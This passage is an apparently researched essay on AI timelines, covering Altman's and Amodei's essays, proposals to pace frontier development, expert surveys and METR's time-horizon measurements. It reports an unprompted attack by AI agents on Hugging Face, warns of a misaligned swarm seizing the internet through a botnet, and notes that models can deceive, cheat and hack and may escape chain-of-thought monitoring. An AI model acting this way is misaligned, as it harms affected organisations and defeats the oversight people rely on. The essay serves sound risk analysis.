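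Altman wrote that the singularity "happens bit by bit", in a passage quoted by TechRadar, and he expected the gradual changes to add up to something big over a few decades. An exponential curve looks steep ahead and flat behind wherever you stand on it, so people get used to each new ability. Altman is probably right about how this feels, but the feeling doesn't show that the change is safe, because people partway up a dangerous curve would be just as comfortable. He also wrote that "we are past the event horizon", which is less reassuring than his title, because a traveller who falls into a large enough black hole notices nothing unusual at the event horizon but can never get out again.

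In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objected that Altman was trying to convince readers that all would be well, and replied that "the default is for everything to be not fine". Altman, however, wanted developers to solve the alignment problem first and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, so the gentle change he described depended on somebody having already done the hardest safety work.

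### Fifty to a hundred years of biology in five to ten

Amodei gave a much more detailed account of the benefits in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He dislikes the term AGI and writes instead about "powerful AI", a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can do anything a person can do at a computer. It could work alone for weeks, and its developers could run millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He sums this up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026, or take much longer.

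Amodei rejects both the idea that such a system would transform the world in seconds or days and the idea that it would add very little. He asks what would limit progress if intelligence were plentiful, as a shortage of planes limits an air force however many pilots it hires. Cells grow at a fixed speed, for example, and physicists can't choose between theories without data from bigger accelerators. Chaotic systems stay unpredictable, laws and habits change slowly, and nobody can break the laws of physics.

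Amodei expects AI to speed up progress in biology roughly tenfold. Perhaps one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, accounts for more than half of the field's progress. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have been made sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei infers that the field is short of talent, and that powerful AI could produce the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10.

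The speedup then depends on how much of the work can't be hurried. Suppose a treatment takes ten years from idea to approval, and one of those years is waiting that intelligence can't shorten. Even if thinking were instant, the treatment would still take a year, a tenfold gain. If three of the ten years were waiting, the gain would be little more than threefold. Amodei allows about a year for a drug that works very well, and points out that regulators approved the COVID vaccines in nine months. Because laboratories could also run many projects side by side, he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, though he is very sceptical of 100 years in one.

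Amodei expects the results to include cures for most mental illness, the prevention of nearly all natural infectious disease, and a fall of 95% or more in cancer. He also expects the human lifespan to double to about 150. This is the weakest of his forecasts, because nobody can tell within ten years whether a treatment lets people live to 150. Amodei acknowledges this and says researchers may most need a reliable biological marker of ageing to test treatments quickly. His timetable for longer lives therefore depends on finding such a marker early, which may not happen.

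Amodei was less confident about the economy. His "dream scenario" was growth of 20% a year in the developing world, which would multiply incomes by about 2.5 in five years and by about 6 in ten. That could bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person, but he offered it as a goal and did not expect it to happen by default. The essay describes what might happen "if everything goes right". It gives a reason to want powerful AI but was not meant to show that the risks are small.

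### The case for releasing AI in steps

Altman explained the reasoning for gradual release in a 2023 post on OpenAI's plans for AGI. If a company worked in secret until it had a superintelligence, everyone else would face one enormous change with no practice. Releasing a series of systems, each somewhat stronger than the last, lets people learn what each one does well and badly, lets governments base rules on real systems, and lets developers correct faults before the next release.

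He added that an early start might make the takeoff slower, because the longer developers wait, the more computing power accumulates for somebody to use all at once. On this view, a near date is safer because a slower takeoff leaves more time to solve safety problems by experiment. But successful products also attract money for more chips and larger models, so early release can speed up the takeoff instead.

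Amodei makes a related case for having a careful company at the front, which he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) describes how he thinks it works. When candidates join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He admits that leading the field also accelerates it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade-off because rivals copy the speed along with the precautions, and he considers even Anthropic's precautions woefully inadequate.

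### When failures teach the right lessons

Flying became safe roughly the way Altman describes. Investigators studied crashes, and manufacturers and airlines changed their aircraft and procedures. This worked because a crash killed hundreds of people at most, and because the next aircraft obeyed the same physics. Learning from AI's failures likewise requires that the early ones be survivable and resemble the later ones.

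People have survived the failures so far. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked to. No one was hurt and the economic damage was small. Yet Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks that might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If he is right, the incident was the kind of failure that gradual release should produce, a small one that warns of a much larger one, but it left developers a year at most to act on the warning.

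Gradual release also requires enough time between releases to learn from each one, which developers often overlook. If they take a year to understand a failure but release a much stronger system every six months, they will have released two more systems by the time they understand it. A company that accepts the case for learning from each release therefore has a reason to slow down whenever it releases systems faster than it can learn from them.

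There is less reason to expect later failures to resemble the early ones. Researchers can now watch for trouble by reading the reasoning that models write out as they work. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has said that this may become less effective as advanced models do more of their computation without writing it down, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. A weak system may also behave well only because it has nothing to gain by behaving badly. Its good record would then be little evidence that a successor able to get away with more would also behave well.

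Amodei's best reply is that today's systems are capable enough for useful alignment research. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then couldn't deceive, cheat or hack to any significant degree. He compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Current models can do all three, so he calls them an almost endless gold mine of insight.

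This is a good reason to study current models, but the bacteria comparison also weakens his case. If the models of 2023 were too simple to teach us much about those of 2026, then those of 2026 may be too simple to teach us much about superintelligence. He would probably reply that the important change was that systems became able to deceive people, and that later ones will do the same things better. That may be true of cheating on tests and breaking into computers, but it is much less clear for a system that understands its overseers better than they understand it.

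Amodei also objects to treating the danger as a roll of "grim cosmic dice", because the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train, test and restrain their systems. He believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but says Amodei asserts the rest without argument. In terms of Bostrom's 2026 model, Amodei is confident that safety work will reduce the risk greatly and quickly.

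Both men have money at stake in what the public believes. Even a sympathetic commentator, in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, called Altman "hardly a disinterested observer". Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions the theory that Amodei's September essay was a marketing ploy before Anthropic sold shares to the public. But the companies could profit from almost anything the two men might say, since promises of cures attract customers and warnings make the product sound powerful. The motive therefore doesn't show whether either message is right, and readers still have to examine the arguments. The conflict of interest matters most for facts that only the companies can see, such as how much AI is speeding up their own research, and those need outside checks.

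### How the leaders changed their minds in 2026

In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the dangers of AI. He wrote that humanity was entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). He feared that AI systems might seize power, that autocratic states might use them for repression, and that individuals might make biological weapons. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*, he thought powerful AI could be two years away, slightly later than the earliest date he had given in 2024.

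Amodei's remedies at that point were safety research, transparency rules and limits on selling advanced chips to China, and he still wanted democracies to move fast enough to stay ahead of autocracies. He also warned against "doomerism", by which he meant a quasi-religious way of thinking about the risks. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thought Amodei had caricatured people more worried than himself and had ended by affirming his commitment to racing. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei worried that governments were slow, comparing politics to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello, but he had not yet asked the industry to slow down for them.

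He did so in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Besides the Hugging Face attack, he gave as his reason that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He wanted companies to improve their models more slowly, without halting training, so that risk prevention could keep up. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the sort of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
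2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Amodei believed that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment. This is close to the short, late pause that Bostrom recommends. Bostrom had to guess how much researchers would learn during such a pause. Amodei's talk of a gold mine gives that guess some support from inside a laboratory, but he did not measure how much they would learn.

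Amodei is asking for a slowdown even though he thinks medical cures are close. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he writes as someone who feels the harm of delay. He still hopes that AI will cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years". He now counts those years from the present, whereas in 2024 he counted them from the arrival of powerful AI.

Altman had already told his staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading laboratories, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). He then said publicly that he agreed with Amodei and that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. He also promised to admit outside evaluators. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI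 CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he said the shift would have drawbacks but was worth making to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the proposal.

Governments were less enthusiastic at first. Alberto quotes President Trump's response that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI.

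### Limits on superintelligence

By November Altman had moved further from the tone of his 2025 essay. He said it would be "very bad" if the world and the AI companies treated the next four years as they had treated the last four. In a New York Times interview, he and Brockman agreed that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea", according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). He warned that this could happen by accident as well as by design.

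On 30 November the two men published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. The two men argued that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. In 2025 Altman planned to solve alignment and then spread superintelligence widely, but he now thinks solving alignment might not be enough. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

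To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, where lower scores are better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words or word fragments. Developers can measure perplexity cheaply, but they can also train a model to write and run programs far better without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so OpenAI would use other tests as well.

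Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, criticized the post in *People must remain in control of the future*, calling it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He has a point, since a limit that can always be raised restrains nobody unless someone other than the companies decides when to raise it.

On the same day, in the second part of his essay, Amodei proposed legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a general rule for pacing. Regulators could block a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* points out that he proposed no figures for the thresholds. Under the speed limit, developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to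 help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, a difference Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The delay shows that a company can be careful without an agreement, but Amodei says that self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public.

He still called a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", citing the benefits of AI, the danger that authoritarian states would build it first, and his belief that people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that a short delay can make the risk very small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that this would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China. He therefore wants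 an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Representative Greg Casar, who with Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, wants to outlaw any AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

### What near dates did to their plans

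Altman and Amodei have prepared more because they expect powerful AI soon, but for years that belief also gave them a reason to build it quickly. If it is coming soon whatever anyone does, a careful company seems more useful leading the field than staying out of it. Both men's companies raced even though the two had considered the risks early. Amodei was working on AI's risks by 2016, long before he co-founded Anthropic. In 2023 Altman, Brockman and their colleague Ilya Sutskever thought AI could conceivably exceed experts in most fields within ten years, and they already suggested that the world might agree on a yearly limit to its progress.

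The two leaders expected a singularity soon, but they changed course only when the danger seemed months away, after a real failure and signs that AI was speeding up its own development. Even then they asked for modest delays, and both companies kept releasing frontier models through the autumn, as *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, notes. On preparation they are now much closer to Bostrom than Kurzweil is, and they want laws that would bind their own companies. But if Lifland is right that preparation takes many years, they began to slow down too late to complete it without a much longer pause than either has accepted.

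## What the evidence says about dates

Kurzweil, Altman and Amodei all expect powerful AI soon. Evidence about their dates includes other experts' forecasts, trends in what AI systems can do, and the accuracy of earlier forecasts. Experts have moved their dates much closer in recent years, and AI systems have improved quickly. But central estimates still range from 2027 to the end of this century, partly because forecasters are predicting different things.

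### What experts expected in 2012 and 2013

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe the survey that Bostrom drew on for *Superintelligence*. Between November 2012 and May 2013 they invited 549 people from four groups, and 170 answered (31%). By HLMI they meant a machine that can do most jobs at least as well as a typical person. They asked each person to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to name the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. These were the median answers:

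| Group | Answered | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Two Oxford conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

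Participants in the AGI conferences strongly influenced the overall median of 2040. They gave 72 of the 170 answers and were already committed to building general AI. The other three groups had medians of 2048 or 2050. The medians also exclude people who answered "never", as 28 did for the 90% question.

Sceptics may have been less willing to answer Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, refused and called it biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 other non-respondents and got three more answers. These gave no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, but three answers are far too few to settle the question.

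The survey also covered what would happen after HLMI. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, and a 75% chance within thirty. The most cited authors gave lower chances, 5% and 50%. On the long-run effect on humanity, respondents gave on average a 52% chance of a good or extremely good outcome, 17% of a roughly neutral one, 13% of a bad one and 18% of an existential catastrophe. The most cited authors put the chance of catastrophe at 8%.

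Müller and Bostrom said they wanted to "gauge the perception" among experts, and that readers should not treat the dates as well-founded predictions. The answers to another question support their caution, because experts who are unsure how HLMI will be built can't say much about when it will arrive. Asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, with no limit on how many they could choose, 48% of respondents chose cognitive science, 40% artificial neural networks and 36% large-scale datasets. Developers have since made most of their progress by training very large neural networks on very large datasets, each of which most respondents had left out.

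### Current forecasts

AI Impacts has run the largest surveys of AI researchers. It published its fourth in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. The figures below come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading AI venues. About 10% replied, and 1,580 of the replies were usable. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Researchers gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest. The expected wait therefore fell from 45 years in the 2016 survey to 18 in the latest.

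AI Impacts' *2023 AI survey of 2778 six things* notes that a single date conceals a great deal of disagreement among the 2023 respondents. The sample probably also has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less of their research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers and found academics more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth, so a sample with more company staff might have produced earlier dates. Company staff know more about unreleased systems, but they have stronger reasons to believe in their own work.

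The Forecasting Research Institute runs monthly surveys of a panel of computer scientists, economists and technologists, as well as the general public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In April and May 2026 it asked about AGI, which it defined strictly, as an AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions.

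Metaculus, a website where anybody can enter a forecast, has two popular questions on AGI, and the predicted dates for both are much earlier. The easier one requires a single system that can pass a type of Turing test, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on the maths section of an American college entrance exam and learn an old video game. The harder one requires a longer Turing test with images and sound, expert-level answers in many subjects, difficult programming, and a robot that can assemble a model car from its instructions.

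The AI Futures Project, where Lifland and Kokotajlo work, gives the earliest dates. In November 2026 its forecasters said that a "superhuman AI researcher", able to take over AI research, would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*). They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

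| Forecasters | When they answered | What must exist | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' researchers | December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 |
| AI Impacts' researchers | December 2024 | Machines that can fully automate every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI better than top professionals at all mainly non-physical occupations | 2050, if before 2100 |
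| Metaculus users | 26 July 2026 | One system that passes the easier set of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users | 26 July 2026 | One system that passes the harder set, including a robot task | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can take over AI research | 2027 |

Different definitions explain some of the spread. A system might automate AI research without being able to practise law, and it might pass every Metaculus test without being able to do either. But automating all white-collar work is close to the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI. The AI Futures Project considers that about as likely as not before 2028, more than twenty years before the panel's median. This gap reflects a real disagreement, because the AI Futures Project expects automated research to produce the remaining abilities quickly and most of the panel evidently doesn't.

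Forecasters who try to model progress tend to fall between these positions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (early 2026), a review of forecasting methods, puts the central estimates of prediction markets and of models based on computing power in the 2030s.

### How the wording moves the date

The two AI Impacts dates in the table are 56 years apart, although both concern machines that can do everything people do for pay. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* offers possible explanations for the same gap in an earlier round of the survey. Only the question about tasks includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations comes after others about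 particular jobs, which may remind people how much those jobs involve. Researchers may also doubt that an occupation is just a collection of tasks.

The form of the question also affects the dates people give. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked some people for the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. People tend to give later dates when they are given the year and asked for the probability.

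Analysts then have to combine the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that they must fit a full probability curve to each person's few answers and then merge the curves, and that both steps require judgment. Such choices can matter a lot. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040, but the mean was 2081, because respondents could pick any year up to 5000 and a few very late answers pulled the mean up.

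Even careful organisations can misreport their own survey results. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of panelists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average expert's answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress. A comment under *Introducing LEAP* records that it corrected the wording after a critic objected. The two quantities can be very different. If everybody were certain that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, the probability that most of the panel would choose it would be zero.

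An October 2026 poll by the news site Cybernews set a lower bar for AGI, defining it as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% of the 103 researchers polled said AGI already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. Yet 52% thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, but its respondents disagree about whether AGI has arrived, and some place it decades away.

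Comparisons over time need the same care. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave 2040 for a machine that matched typical people in most professions. Twelve years later, the latest AI Impacts respondents gave 2042 for a machine that beat everyone at everything. Because the two groups were predicting different things, the similar dates don't show that opinion has stayed the same. AI Impacts' own series is the better guide to changes in opinion, because it has kept nearly the same questions since 2016.

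### How METR measures progress

Surveys record beliefs about AI, but forecasters can also measure what AI systems do. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models soon get nearly full marks on any given test, and researchers then replace it with a harder one whose scores aren't comparable. Forecasters therefore can't draw a long trend from test scores alone.

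METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, solved part of this problem by measuring every task in human working time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR introduced the method in 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. It works like this:

1. METR collects software tasks that range from a few seconds of work to many hours.
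2. Skilled people attempt them, with extra pay for speed or success. METR takes a type of average (the geometric mean) of the times of those who succeed.
3. AI models attempt the same tasks, and METR records whether each attempt succeeds.
4. METR fits a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the human time a task takes. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

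A two-hour horizon therefore means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks like METR's that take a skilled person two hours. The model itself may finish much sooner, and the horizon doesn't mean that it can do everything a person can do in two hours.

The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. METR first estimated that it doubled about every seven months, or grew by a factor of 3.3 a year (*METR Time Horizons*). METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gave a doubling time of roughly four months.

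In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model often fails, and it had few that were long enough. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January version took people eight hours or more. Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, the curve crosses 50% beyond the data, and a few lucky or unlucky attempts can move that point by many hours. METR also stopped its human testers after eight hours, so it has to estimate how long people would need for longer tasks.

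Even below that limit, the measurements are imprecise. METR doubled its number of long tasks in January, but the upper end of its range for Claude Opus 4.5 was still 2.3 times the central estimate. An error of that size is about 1.2 doublings, which would shift a forecast by only five months at one doubling every four months. Errors in the doubling time affect forecasts more because they accumulate with every doubling.

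### From a working month to a date for AGI

Suppose Mythos Preview really had a horizon of 16 hours when METR tested it in March 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour year. The number of doublings from one to the other is

log₂(167 ÷ 16) = 3.4

If the length of software task that an AI system has an even chance of completing doubles every 89 days, it would reach one month after about 10 months, in January 2027. Doubling every four months, it would take about 14 months, and doubling every seven months, about 24, which is March 2028.

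The forecast date depends heavily on the doubling time. A forecaster who started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50-minute time horizon in February 2025 and used METR's original doubling time of seven months would have predicted a horizon of one working month in the middle of 2029. Second Thoughts argued in 2025 that METR's results were little help in predicting when AGI would arrive, except as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. They are still little help in predicting that date, but the trend has been faster since then, so they are now weaker evidence against those forecasts.

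To turn this into a date for AGI, forecasters must first allow for reliability. Few employers would keep somebody who failed half of their assignments. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. METR's curve has the form

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

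where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Opus 4.5's two horizons give b = 0.58. On the same curve, tasks that it would complete 95% of the time take a person just under two minutes. That figure may be too pessimistic, because a faulty task can make a model fail at any length, but it shows how far a 50% horizon is from dependable work.

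In April 2026, the best 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. If that eightfold gap persists, reaching 80% success on a month-long task will take three more doublings than reaching 50% success.

| Doubling time | 50% success on a working month | 80% success on a working month |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | October 2027 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | May 2028 |
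| 7 months | March 2028 | December 2029 |

The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected slower progress than this. They predicted that the best 80% horizon would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, doubling about every seven months. At that pace it would reach eight hours in about September 2027. But their median date for eight hours was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028, so many of them must have expected progress to slow sharply after 2026. They may also have doubted that METR could build long enough tasks in time. METR's result for Mythos Preview arrived near the end of the survey, too late for many of them to consider.

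METR's horizons also need adjusting for unstructured work. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a definite way to tell whether the answer is right, but much professional work has neither. An engineer on a month-long project has to find out what the customer wants, notice when the plan has stopped making sense, and persuade colleagues to change it. Nobody knows how much shorter the horizons would be on such projects. The gap could stay the same for years or close quickly as developers train models on longer projects.

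Most jobs also involve different kinds of tasks from software work. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested models on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from across the US economy and collected more than 60,000 ratings of the results from experienced workers. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in mid-2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025. Models were therefore already fairly good at ordinary office tasks when their horizons on METR's software tasks were still under an hour, but they improved at the office tasks steadily rather than in sudden jumps.

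If that trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect 88–97% success on most text-based tasks by 2030. This would transform office work but fall short of AGI, because success means only "minimally sufficient quality", a model would still fail up to 12% of the time, and the estimate excludes physical work. A forecast based on this study can reasonably put human-level AI several years later than one based on METR's, even if both sets of measurements are accurate.

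### How earlier forecasts turned out

Enthusiasts have often been wrong about dates. Fisher and Severini (2025) recount in *Making AI Inevitable* that in the 1900s the American historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the growth of coal production and extended it to human thought. He predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. His method was much like Kurzweil's, except that Kurzweil extrapolates from computing rather than coal.

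Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala made the best-known study of AI forecasts in 2012, in *How We're Predicting AI*. They collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to the 1950s. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and like earlier predictions that had already failed. Müller and Bostrom cited later work by Armstrong and Sotala when they warned that AI forecasts tend to cluster around 25 years ahead.

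A record like this shows that experts knew little about when AGI would arrive, but it doesn't show that AGI is far away. If forecasters have said "twenty years" since 1950 regardless of the evidence, you can learn almost nothing from hearing it again, and the true date could be earlier or later than they think. It would be reasonable to expect the next prediction to fail too, as sceptics sometimes do, if nothing else had changed since the 1960s, but machines can now write working programs on request.

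Sceptics have made large errors as well. In 2006, the organisers of a conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary asked when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 50 said more than fifty years and another 50 said never. Nobody can yet show that those answers are wrong, but few surveys of researchers would produce them today.

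AI Impacts' surveys also suggest that researchers have been too slow to adjust their forecasts. Their date for HLMI has moved earlier in every round since 2016, by twelve years between 2022 and 2023 alone. If they had used all the evidence available to them, the date should have moved later about as often as earlier. Each year without HLMI should even push it slightly later, because that year rules out the earliest possible dates. Researchers seem to have kept underestimating how much progress the next few years would bring.

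Specialists who follow the field closely have also underestimated how fast it is moving. In November 2026 METR published a report on its investigation inside Anthropic, where it had access to internal data and unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the main finding was that by October the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher known for taking short timelines seriously, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Kokotajlo had thought there was only about a 4% chance that benchmark trends would accelerate as they did.

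The METR report is strong evidence because METR saw figures that outsiders can't see, but METR said the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The measure may overstate general progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgment. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The section "How much warning there would be" discusses how much of the acceleration comes from AI itself.

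The report moved some forecasts by years. Lifland changed his median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz also expects rapid progress but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and says people should have learned most of this from what the companies had already said.

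There is good reason not to follow the latest revision too closely, because the forecast moved several years later and then back again within two years, and it could easily move again. In early 2025 Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion had just moved from 2027 to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. By December 2025 his group had rebuilt its model, and AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than before. In August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Three months later the group was back at 2027. The group deserves credit for publishing and explaining each change.

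Success at short-term forecasting doesn't show whose long-term dates are right either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups predicted 2025's results about equally well, and the later group's small lead could easily have been chance. People can also agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about how much those scores matter. Lifland and Erdil, for instance, disagree mainly about whether better scores will soon lead to wider changes in research and the economy.

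Fisher and Severini go further and argue that disputes over AI's future rest mostly on people's views of history and technological change, and less on technical facts. This explains well how someone can look at METR's chart and still expect AGI in 2060. A person who thinks new technologies usually take decades to show their effects will expect obstacles that can't appear on the chart. But technical facts have changed people's minds, including Lifland's, and if the time horizon stopped growing for two years, they would presumably change back.

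### Which dates remain possible

The trends deserve more weight than the surveys for the next two or three years, because they record what systems have done and because surveyed researchers have reacted slowly. They deserve less weight for later years, because a small change in the doubling time adds up over several years and no test yet covers the work that would separate a very good programming system from AGI. For dates beyond about 2035 there is little evidence except opinion, which has a poor record.

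The evidence nearly rules out only the earliest dates, and only for the most demanding definitions. Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, including physical work, will almost certainly not exist by the end of 2027, because somebody would have to build and install an enormous number of robots first. But METR's trend is consistent with a system that can take over AI research in 2027, and informed forecasters put the chance near 50%.

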